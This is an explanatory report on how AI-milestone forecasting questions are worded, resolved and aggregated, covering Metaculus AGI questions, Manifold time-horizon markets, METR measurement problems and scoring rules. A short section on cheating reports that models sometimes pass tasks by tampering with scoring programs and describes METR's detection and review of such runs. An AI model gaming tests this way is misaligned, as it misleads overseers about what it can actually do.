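The weaker question requires a single unified system, because one system that can both hold a conversation and play Atari games is better evidence of generality than two systems that each do one. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the Atari-playing system Agent57 appeared, and says the Montezuma and unified-system requirements have kept it open. GPT-3 could not play Atari games and Agent57 could not hold a conversation, so the rule excludes this pairing. A general-purpose model like Astra comes much closer, since the same model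 can see the screen, choose the moves and explain them.

The question was still open in late October 2026, so no demonstration or developer's claim had yet persuaded the people who resolve it. It does not appear to have resolved or gained new clarifications by early December. The same is true of the stricter question.

### The stricter question

The stricter question drops the "weakly" and replaces all four tests. Its tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", which allows them to be much harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of the rules from March 2026, and the criteria are:

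- The system reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The judges' instructions are to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. One pass is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.
- With suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, the system assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
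- It averages at least 90% across all the subjects in a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with its first attempt at each.

Here too one unified system must do everything, and it should be able to report on its progress while building the car.

The model car test probably accounts for much of the gap between the two dates. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had an estimate of May 2029, while the median for the first general AI was June 2033. If forecasters expect a demanding Turing test to be passed four years earlier, they presumably think another test will take longer, most likely the robotics one. The comparison is rough because the two Turing tests have different rules and only 175 people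 had answered the narrower question.

Even these criteria may not capture what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve on whether its creator feels comfortable using the term AGI for the system that eventually meets the criteria. In April 2026, its few traders put the probability that the Metaculus question is too weak at 76%. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities, might still pass.

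### Why neither date is the arrival of AGI

When the median on the weaker question was January 2026, The Decoder reported it under the headline *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The article lists the question's tests, but someone who saw only the headline would expect far more than a chatbot that is good at school mathematics and an old video game.

The error can go in either direction. A system could pass all four of the weaker tests and still be unable to run a research project or hold an office job. AI could also transform the economy while both questions stay open. AI 2027's superhuman coder doesn't need to be able to play Atari games, build model cars or pretend to be human. The leading company could also keep such a system secret, and the Metaculus questions count only publicly described systems.

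A company's announcement doesn't settle the matter either. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested on 3 September 2026 that AGI had arrived at about that time. The weaker question accepts a credible statement from a developer, but only a statement that the system meets the four criteria. A claim to have built AGI isn't enough, because a developer could believe it without having tested the system on Montezuma's Revenge, the game used in one of the criteria.

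Combining the dates shows that the question titles alone are an unreliable guide to what is being forecast. In the same October 2026 listing, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general" system. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. The order doesn't make sense as a timeline of AI becoming steadily more general, but it makes some sense if a superintelligence could exist before anyone connects it to a robot and has it build a model Ferrari, as the general AI question requires.

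### Do forecasters read the rules?

Critics of these questions suspect that many forecasters make the same mistake as headline readers and predict when AI will seem generally intelligent, rather than when a system will pass the four tests. If other forecasters do predict when a system will pass the tests, the community prediction mixes forecasts of two different events, and its median could fall at a date that neither group finds especially likely. More forecasters would not fix this, because the disagreement is partly about what the question means.

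Some indirect evidence supports the suspicion. Metaculus members can vote on the factors that matter most to a forecast. On the stricter question in March 2026, a war between China and Taiwan led with 84 votes, followed by strong American regulation of AI companies with 52. The other factors displayed included funding, electricity and reliable AI agents, but none was about model cars or Turing tests. Still, a war that cut off the supply of chips would delay almost any AI milestone, so a forecaster who knew the rules could have voted the same way.

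Other forecasters do read the resolution criteria. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which took its definition from Metaculus, one trader bet 500 units of play money on No, citing the Montezuma and unified-system requirements. The share of forecasters who read the criteria carefully is unknown and may well differ between the two questions.

Metaculus could replace the old tests with ones that better match what people now mean by AGI, but forecasts from different years would then no longer be comparable. If it had switched to a harder test each time models passed one, the median date might have moved later even as forecasters became more optimistic about AI. With the same tests throughout, a change in the median may reflect a change in beliefs rather than a change in the question.

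This is a good argument for leaving a question unchanged, but the weaker question has changed somewhat. Its title no longer includes "Artificial General Intelligence", its SAT test no longer limits training data, and the moderators settled on a demanding reading of its Turing test. The group of forecasters has also grown, from about 20 people to 747 by The Decoder's count, and to more than twice that now. Small differences between forecasts made years apart could therefore come from changes in the rules or in who was forecasting. Large differences are more informative, but they still concern only the four tests. A new question with better criteria could run alongside the old one, as the stricter question has done, without interrupting the older series.

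## Who decides the answer, and what happens when the measure fails

Even well-drafted resolution criteria need someone to apply them. For Metaculus' weaker question on general AI, the question's author and two experts he chooses settle disputes, but most platforms use one standing procedure for all their questions. The procedure hardly matters until the resolution source changes its method, drops the measure or admits that the number has become unreliable. In 2026 this happened to METR's time horizon, on which many AI questions depend.

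### Staff, creators and a named judge

On Metaculus, staff and moderators resolve questions. They can treat similar cases alike, and they have considerable power to interpret the rules. For example, they decided that a Loebner-type Turing test has to be adversarial. But a moderator who did not write a question may have to guess what its author wanted to know.

On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally resolves it. Creators know what they meant, but they may have a conflict of interest if they own shares in one of the answers. The creator of Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* avoided that conflict by promising not to trade. The market asked whether less than a year would pass between AI succeeding at more than 50% of tasks of 15 to 60 minutes and succeeding at more than 50% of tasks of one to four hours. Evidence could come from OpenAI,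 METR or another large AI organization, on any suitable set of tasks. Results from outsiders also counted if the creator was more than 90% confident in them. The creator eventually resolved the market Yes. Rules this loose seldom leave a question unresolved, because the creator can use whatever evidence turns up, but traders have to forecast what will convince the creator.

Eli Lifland resolves the questions in AI Digest's yearly survey. Forecasters therefore know whose interpretation counts, and a single judge is likely to rule consistently. Lifland also co-wrote AI 2027, so some of his rulings bear on his own published predictions. He enters the survey too, but he is anonymous on the leaderboard, so he has less to gain from rulings that favour his forecasts. He still has an interest in how well the scenario does, but most of the questions rest on published figures, which leaves little room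 for that interest to affect his rulings.

### Real-money exchanges

Kalshi writes and publishes the rules for each contract, including the deadline and the acceptable sources, and its staff apply them to decide the outcome. The exchange collects fees whichever side wins, so it has less reason than a trader to prefer one answer. A trader who disagrees with a decision has to persuade Kalshi to change it.

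Polymarket usually settles questions through an outside system, the UMA optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it. The proposer and any challenger each put down a deposit. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the answer. The losing side forfeits its deposit, which discourages careless proposals and challenges.

Orrery, a website that tracks Polymarket prices, lists this oracle as the settlement source for a question about the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks AI models by users' votes. The question was whether the next Claude Mythos model on the leaderboard would start with a score of at least 1520. By 16 August 2026, the price of Yes had reached 100%, up 23 points in a day. Token holders would have little to dispute, because the score is public and the threshold is fixed.

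A question on whether some company has built AGI would be much harder for the oracle. UMA rewards voters who side with the majority, so each voter has a reason to predict how the others will vote, and the popular meaning of a term could prevail over its written definition. Voters may also own shares in the market they are judging. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* acknowledged in January 2026 a lot of noise about disputed resolutions, but its author's impression was that the exchanges had handled them as well as possible. Even so, it is easier to agree on whether a head of state has left office than on whether a machine is generally intelligent.

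### A panel's later opinion

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asks whether most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. This method needs no benchmark or company statement. The panelists can weigh evidence that no question writer could have foreseen and apply the milestone's ordinary meaning instead of a proxy.

When a panel's vote decides the answer, forecasters are predicting the panel's opinion, which can change for reasons that have little to do with AI. Members may leave, and those who stay may raise their standard for what counts as AGI as AI improves. Panelists also help decide the outcome they are forecasting, although each has little influence because several hundred people vote.

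The answer to LEAP's early question about slow, moderate and rapid progress also depends on the panel's opinion, since panelists will eventually choose among the three descriptions. When the institute reported the 23% for rapid progress as a probability, a reader raised two objections.

One objection was that panelists will choose the best-fitting description, even if it fits badly. The rapid description included AI that writes prize-winning novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. If AI had done only some of this by 2030, a panelist could still find that description the closest to the truth of the three.

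The reader also objected that the answers were not probabilities. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning, and with good polling, a predicted 55% share might make victory nearly certain. Likewise, nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from the shares they predicted.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the wording in late 2025. The AGI question avoids the problem because "most panelists agree" either happens or doesn't, so forecasters can give it a probability. A question writer who relies on a panel should therefore ask for the chance of a particular verdict and decide in advance who will vote. Choosing the voters in advance matters in practice for LEAP because the institute plans to run its monthly surveys only through 2028, and the vote on the three descriptions is due in December 2030.

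### The August 2026 time-horizon market

In the Manifold market "Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?", traders bet on the highest 50% time horizon METR would measure for any AI model released by 31 August 2026. The market was set to close on 31 October, which gave METR two months to test models released just before the deadline.

The creator divided the possible answers into six ranges and calculated how fast horizons would have to double to reach each one.

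| Answer | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | More than 9 months |
| 6 to 8 hours | 7 to 9 months |
| 8 to 12 hours | 5.3 to 7 months |
| 12 to 16 hours | 4.5 to 5.3 months |
| 16 to 24 hours | 3.7 to 4.5 months |
| 24 hours or more | 3.7 months or less |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, and METR measured it at 2.28 hours. Reaching 12 hours from there takes about 2.4 doublings. The deadline is nearly 13 months after GPT-5's release, so each doubling can take at most 5.3 months. A trader asked about a doubling time of five months, which would give about 13 hours by the deadline.

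This conversion was out of date within months. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a revised horizon of about 3 hours for GPT-5, although the model had not changed. Going from 3 hours to 12 takes only two doublings, or about one every six months, so the same ranges now implied slower progress.

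The market's creator had expected METR to add harder tasks, so the rules refer to whatever METR reports as its "headline" result. The market might resolve N/A if METR stopped publishing a headline result and its new tests differed too much from those of mid-2025.

### METR's results before the market closed

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public list of results. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours that overlaps four of the market's six ranges. On the same day, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

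The reason is a shortage of long tasks. The suite has about 230 tasks, and METR (2026) notes in a progress report that most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. METR fits a curve to each model's results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a skilled person needs, h the 50% horizon, and b the steepness of the fall. If the model fails on few tasks even at the long end, METR has little evidence to show where the curve drops to 50%.

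Results for earlier models show the problem growing. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. GPT-5.2 had a 50% horizon of about 5.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 13.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months later, had a 50% horizon of about 12.0 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes over the same two months.

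The curve for Opus 4.6 is therefore flatter. Its two horizons imply a b of about 0.6, compared with 0.8 for GPT-5.2. On a flat curve, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same steepness, its 50% horizon would have been about 17 hours. A few more successful runs could have moved the result into the market's next range.

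METR's staff were open about this. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted people should take its warnings about noise in the results literally. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, gives another cause in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). For the longest tasks, METR more often has to estimate how long humans take instead of measuring it.

The human times are uncertain even when METR has measured them. METR averages the successful human attempts at a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without that assumption. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could multiply or divide them by 2.3. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours, which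 spans all six answers in the market.

The choice of statistical model also affects the answer. METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%, enough to move Opus 4.6 from "12 to 16 hours" to "8 to 12". METR also lowered its published estimate for this model from about 14.5 hours in February to about 12 after correcting a statistical mistake on 3 March.

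Doubling times are much more robust. They changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally leaves the ratios between them intact. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR assigned more capable people to the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested. Even so, a question about the ratio of the best horizon to GPT-5's, measured on the same tasks, would probably have been sounder than one about hours.

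Even a reliable ratio between time horizons can represent an easy or a hard improvement, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. All the answers in the August market are above 30 minutes, so traders who extrapolated from the period when models were moving through the easier range may have expected too much progress.

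### Cheating and the meaning of "released"

Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for signs of this, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. The time horizon is higher if the cheating runs count as successes than if they count as failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was so large that in June 2026 METR published three values, depending on how it counted the cheating, and did not consider them robust. The market's reference to a headline result settles which value to use only if METR singles one out.

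The word "released" was also ambiguous. METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which may have differed from the version that customers used. A company can also offer a preview to only a few organizations. The rules don't specify whether an early version or a limited preview counts as released.

METR's policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public, so this model's appearance on the list suggests METR considered it released. A creator who insisted on general availability could still exclude it. Without Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer might have depended on Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12.0 hours is on the boundary between two ranges. The creator would have needed METR's unrounded figure to choose between them.

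The two-month buffer did not help much, at least in its first five weeks. METR says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, that it has limited capacity, and that it may skip some models. By mid-August, METR had not listed horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. On 6 October, the latest entry in the page's log was still from 8 May.

### How the market should have resolved

The market's outcome is unconfirmed because the latest available copy dates from 7 February 2026. The most direct reading of its rules gives "16 to 24 hours", since METR's figure for the leading model was at least 16 hours and a creator who took that figure at face value would choose the range that starts there. Traders gave that range a 16% chance on 7 February.

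But "at least 16" is also true of a model with a horizon of 30 hours, and the estimated interval extends well below 16. The annulment clause applies only if METR stops publishing a headline result, but METR did publish one and warned that it was unreliable. A creator could reasonably have chosen "16 to 24 hours" or annulled the market.

On 20 November, three weeks after the closing date, METR published better evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Astra could not have counted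 in any case, because OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, three days after the market's cutoff.

The market's rules leave it unclear whether new measurements of older models count. They set a release deadline and a closing date, but no deadline for METR to publish. A creator who resolved the market late could have used the November results. The rules of Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* prevent this by using the highest value "as reported by METR as of April 30, 2026". That wording also determines which figure counts if METR revises its estimates, as it did in March.

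A lower bound is easier to handle in another market, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, because it has a separate answer for each threshold, from "more than 6 hours" to "more than 50 hours". The creator can resolve each answer as soon as a model passes its threshold. A result of "at least 16 hours" settles every threshold up to 14 hours and leaves those from 16 hours up open until METR has better tests. This market also accepts any AI system that METR measures by the end of 2026, so nobody has to decide what "released" means.

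### What METR's staff expected

People at METR anticipated this difficulty. In late 2025, Nikola Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author on AI 2027's timelines supplement, informally polled METR staff about the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32. These estimates assumed that METR would still be reporting a measure similar to its existing one. On average, respondents gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have an unambiguous answer.

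The poll was small, and Jurkovic thought its respondents might expect slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole. But the respondents knew which tasks METR had and which it was trying to build. Jurkovic explained that METR lacked tasks longer than eight hours and that its attempts to make more might all fail.

Combining the estimates gives about a 41% chance that the question would be answerable and the horizon above 16 hours (0.60 × 0.68). Quoting only the 68% would leave out the staff's most useful estimate, the 60% chance that the question would be answerable.

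Market prices have the same gap. When a Manifold creator annuls a market, traders get their play money back, so a likely annulment gives them no reason to lower an answer's price. The price is the probability of that answer if the market resolves. When the poll came up in the discussion of the August market, one trader remarked that a 40% chance of ambiguity "seems pretty bad", but a reader could not have seen that risk in the prices.

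METR published new time horizons before the end of 2026. If the reported figure of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra is right, it exceeds both of the poll's thresholds. Someone would still have to decide whether a measure based on much longer and more open-ended tasks is similar enough to the one the staff had in mind.

### The fine print in AI Digest's 2026 survey

AI Digest's 2026 survey also has a question on METR's time horizon. The question's fine print addresses several of these problems in advance, and each clause rules out one way of getting a number that would mislead forecasters.

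The "no pass@k" clause rules out giving a model k attempts at a task and counting the task as passed if any one of them succeeds. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, for an average success rate of around one half. If a single success were enough, it would have passed about two thirds of the tasks, and its time horizon would have been longer with no improvement in the model. The clause matters in practice because someone who delegates a day's work usually can't tell which of several attempts is the good one.

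**Human cost parity** means that the AI may not cost more than paying a person to do the same task. Otherwise a developer could set a record by spending thousands of dollars on computing power for work an engineer would do for a few hundred.

If a model saw the test problems or their solutions during training, known as contamination, its score partly reflects memory. METR keeps some of its tasks private and uses only services that don't retain them, but it cannot keep every task secret forever. A contamination clause lets the judge reject a suspicious result without annulling the whole question.

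A successor-suite clause allows results on new tasks to count if METR replaces its current ones. This is the opposite of the August market's annulment rule, and it suits a benchmark that has to change to remain useful. The clause makes an answer more likely, but it allows the measure to shift while the question is open, as GPT-5's horizon did in January 2026. A question writer can reduce that risk by requiring METR to test at least one older model on both sets of tasks, which would show how much of a change comes from the tasks.

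All these clauses still require judgment. Lifland may have to estimate what a person would charge, or decide whether a new suite is really a successor. But forecasters have at least read the rules for these decisions, whereas the creator of the August market would have had to improvise.

### Three other measures that failed

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. Its problems come from real open-source software, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well.

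The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a score above 84% may partly reflect luck or memorized answers. A question about reaching 95% would have a clear answer with little meaning. Writers should keep thresholds well below a benchmark's maximum unless someone has checked the hardest problems, and should state in the question what happens if the benchmark's maintainers or a credible audit find it defective. The simplest rule is to annul the question if the defect is found before any model reaches the threshold.

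AI Digest had to annul the 2025 survey question about OpenAI's persuasion risk rating because OpenAI dropped that category. Resolving the question with the last published rating would have rewarded people who forecast "no change", even though OpenAI had stopped rating that risk.

When a company controls the scale, the rules should state what happens if it renames, merges or abandons a category. If the company renames a category but keeps essentially the same definition, the question can continue under the new name. If the category disappears, annulling the question is usually right. A companion question on whether the company will keep publishing the rating would let forecasters estimate that risk.

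The ambiguity in ARC-AGI-3 comes from the software around the model. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The same model was tested with two different harnesses, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage the information available to it during a long session.

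Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness is better for comparing models, and the other better shows what Astra can do with suitable software. A question on whether any AI would reach 80% by the end of 2026 could resolve Yes or No depending on which score the judge used. The rules should name the harness as well as the benchmark, or state that the highest verified score under any harness counts.

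## How many forecasts become one number

Forecasters can read the same rules and still disagree, so a platform must combine their forecasts into one figure. Metaculus calculates a median from the probabilities and dates its members enter. Manifold uses the market price after the latest trade.

### The community prediction on Metaculus

Metaculus calculates its community prediction as the median of its members' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight because older ones may predate important news. In June 2026, Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* still described the community prediction as a time-weighted combination of all individual forecasts. The community prediction excludes bots' forecasts by default.

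Under the site's long-standing formula, only each member's latest forecast counts. The forecasts are numbered from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and each has a weight proportional to e^√n. Suppose five people have answered a yes-or-no question:

| Forecaster | Position (n) | Forecast | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 (oldest) | 30% | 2.7 | 9% |
| Ben | 2 | 20% | 4.1 | 14% |
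| Carla | 3 | 35% | 5.7 | 19% |
| David | 4 | 70% | 7.4 | 25% |
| Emma | 5 (newest) | 60% | 9.4 | 32% |

The weighted median is the forecast at which the shares of weight, added up from the lowest forecast to the highest, reach half. Ben, Ada and Carla together have 43% of the weight. Emma's share brings the total to 75%, so the community prediction is her forecast of 60%. Without weights, the median would be Carla's forecast of 35%.

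An extreme forecast has little effect on a median. If David had entered 99%, the community prediction would still be 60%, while the simple average would have risen from 43% to 49%. The timing of a forecast can matter much more. If Ada returns and confirms her forecast of 30%, it becomes the newest one and the community prediction drops to 35%, although nobody has changed their mind.

On questions about dates, each member enters a probability distribution. Metaculus combines these into one distribution, using the same weights, and shows its median and quartiles. A wide gap between the quartiles can therefore mean that every forecaster is unsure, or that each is confident but they disagree.

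The formula uses the order of the forecasts but doesn't account for shifts in opinion. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) proposes a method that detects when the pattern of forecasts changes, presumably because of news, and gives less weight to the forecasts made before the change. In one example, a 2017 question on whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, the method finds a probable shift in early August. It gives later forecasts weights of 0.8 to 1 and earlier ones less than 0.25.

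Across 650 Metaculus questions, their method did better than standard ones, including one that steadily discounts forecasts as they age. But their data did not identify the forecasters, so someone who updated ten times was counted ten times. The result suggests that discounting forecasts by order alone wastes information, though it doesn't show how much the community prediction would improve.

### The price on Manifold

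A Manifold trader doesn't have to wait for someone to take the other side of a bet. An automated market maker, a program with its own pool of YES and NO shares, trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Manifold Markets' *Maniswap* explains the simplest version, in which the number of YES shares in the pool (y) times the number of NO shares (n) stays constant:

y × n = k

The probability is the NO shares' fraction of the pool:

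P = n / (y + n)

A pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares stands at 50%, and k is 10,000. Suppose a trader spends 50 mana, Manifold's play money, on YES:

1. One YES and one NO share together always pay 1 mana, so the program can turn the 50 mana into 50 shares of each kind. The pool now has 150 YES and 150 NO.
2. To bring the product back to 10,000, the pool must shrink to 66.7 YES shares. The trader receives the other 83.3.
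3. The new price is 150 / (66.7 + 150), or about 69%.

The trader paid an average of 0.60 mana per share, but the price rose throughout the purchase and the last fraction of a share cost 0.69. Someone who thought the true probability was 60% should have stopped after spending about 22 mana, when the price reached 0.60.

The size of the pool determines how far one purchase moves the price. With 1,000 shares of each kind, the same 50 mana would have raised the price only to 52%. Many AI markets have pools closer in size to the small one. In Manifold's market on whether AI will surpass all living humans in coding ability, one trader moved the price from 39% to 45% with 10 mana, when the site was offering newcomers 1,000 mana. Under the simple formula, that jump implies a pool of about 119 YES and 76 NO shares.

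Other traders can undo such a move cheaply. In the example, someone who still thinks the probability is 50% can spend 33 mana on NO, which returns the price to 50% and buys them 83 NO shares at about 0.40 mana each. But someone has to notice the price and care enough to trade, so in a market with few visitors the published probability may reflect one person's opinion for weeks.

Manifold uses a modified formula that makes better use of the money in the pool. Under the simple one, a market can open at 20% only with four YES shares for every NO share. A creator who puts in 100 mana could use 100 YES shares but only 25 NO shares, and the other 75 would sit idle. The modified version keeps y^p × n^(1−p) constant, and the probability is

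P = pn / (pn + (1 − p)y)

When the pool has equal numbers of YES and NO shares, P equals p, so the creator can open the market at 20% by setting p to 0.2 and using all 100 shares of each kind. When p is 0.5, the two formulas give the same prices, so the worked example also holds for a Manifold market that opens at 50% with this pool.

### Why honest forecasts score best

Metaculus members don't bet anything on their forecasts, so the site needs a score that rewards them for entering what they really believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for YES and 0 for NO, so a lower score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

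| Forecast | Brier score if NO | Brier score if YES | Log score if NO | Log score if YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.006 | 0.846 | −0.08 | −2.53 |
| 45% | 0.203 | 0.303 | −0.60 | −0.80 |

The person who forecast 8% does much better if the question resolves NO, while the person who cautiously forecast 45% does much better if it resolves YES. One outcome can't show which of them is the better forecaster, because events with a probability of 8% do sometimes happen.

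Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best average score by reporting exactly what they believe. For the Brier score, the proof is short. If someone believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The term (p − q)² is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 8% and reports 8% expects a score of 0.074. Reporting 45% to look moderate raises the expected score to 0.211.

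Some reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability assigned to the correct answer. When asked whether a die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72, but someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic rule. Its Baseline score gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect 28 points for forecasting 80%, 21 for 90%, and minus 34 for 99%. The rule penalizes confident mistakes severely. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the raw log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

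Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts from people who want a good average score, but they can fail when forecasters want something else. Hassoun and colleagues note that they fail if the prize goes to the overall winner. A forecaster who agrees with everyone else is unlikely to finish first, so a contestant may do better by exaggerating and hoping for an unusual year. The leaderboard of AI Digest's yearly survey creates the same incentive for anyone who cares mainly about first place.

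Metaculus tournaments divide prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, which measures how much better they did than the others. Metaculus considers this method essentially proper, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities, when a tournament has enough independent questions. AI milestones are not very independent, since a year of rapid progress would make many of them happen sooner. In such a year, someone who overstated every probability could win on most questions. Metaculus can give closely related questions less weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

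### How many people are behind the number

Reports often present a community prediction as the view of a crowd. The number of forecasters on Metaculus' AI questions varies enormously:

| Question | Date of count | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | 26 October 2026 | about 1,900 |
| First weakly general AI system | 26 October 2026 | about 1,800 |
| Highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 | 26 October 2026 | 755 |
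| Human extinction within five years of AGI | 26 October 2026 | 168 |
| US employment five years after AGI | 26 October 2026 | 28 |
| Score of 1.5 on RE-Bench | 11 August 2025 | 13 |
| 8-hour, 80% time horizon, OpenAI model of GPT-4.1's size | 5 August 2026 | 2 |
| 8-hour, 80% time horizon, Google model of Gemini 2.5 Pro's size | 17 August 2025 | 1 |

The label "Community Prediction" can be misleading. On the Gemini question, Metaculus displayed a Community Prediction of 18 July 2029, with quartiles of 4 December 2028 and 4 March 2030, but all three dates came from one person. The quartiles show how unsure that person was, not how much forecasters disagreed.

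The RE-Bench estimate is less arbitrary because it has 13 forecasters, but the e^√n formula gives the four newest forecasts more than half the weight. *Analysing individual contributions*, a study of Metaculus data, finds that one person's forecasts move the community prediction less when a question has more forecasters.

Even on questions with many forecasts, a small share of them has most of the weight. If all 1,800 forecasts on weakly general AI are still active, the newest 57 or so have half the weight, and the newest 190 or so have 90%. This lets the community prediction on a popular question respond quickly to news, but it also lets a few dozen people attracted by a headline shift the median noticeably, even if no one else updates their forecast.

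The forecasts also aren't independent. Metaculus says crowds are accurate because individual biases cancel out, but only if the whole group isn't biased in the same direction. Members can see the community prediction, and copying it earns a decent score because it beats most individuals. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* says its author usually moves toward the crowd when a popular question prompts a new forecast. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, and for longer in many tournaments, so at least the earliest forecasts are made without it, but on a question open since 2020 the prediction has long been visible.

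A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objects that an expert can't stake more than someone who is guessing. On a prediction market, the expert could buy more shares. But traders who are richer or overconfident can also buy more, and in a small pool their purchases are enough to set the price.

Metaculus also tried a second figure that gave more weight to members with better track records. For questions resolved in 2021, this figure had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community prediction. The difference is too small to matter much to a reader, and Metaculus retired the second figure in November 2024.

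More forecasters should make an estimate more stable, but the benefit is hard to measure. One analysis in the discussion of *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* found that popular questions look easier almost entirely because more of them have nearly certain answers. Only 22 questions had at least 256 forecasters and a probability between 5% and 95%, so the results are rough for popular, uncertain questions, which include many about AI milestones.

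### Money and attention on distant questions

Scoring rules and markets reward accuracy only when a question resolves. For a milestone years away, that reward may be too distant or too small to influence what people do now.

Buying a share in a prediction market ties up money until the question resolves. Suppose a trader gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving within three years, and savings pay 4% a year. A NO share should be worth 95 cents on average in three years, so the trader should pay no more than 84 cents for it today. By the same reasoning, a YES share is worth about 4 cents today. If YES shares trade anywhere between 4 and 16 cents, this trader has no reason to buy either side, so the market price can stay well above 5% even if everyone agrees with the trader's forecast.

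Exchanges can offset this by paying interest on money held in open positions. Interest of 4% would close the gap in the example. A play-money site can lend traders part of their stake, which they can then use for other bets. There is little direct evidence on whether either measure makes prices for distant AI milestones more accurate.

**Payouts after a transformative event.** A trader who had bought NO in the superhuman-coding market explained, "If Yes we are doomed therefore no." Winnings from YES are useless to someone who expects disaster if the milestone arrives, so this trader would buy NO even while believing that YES was likely.

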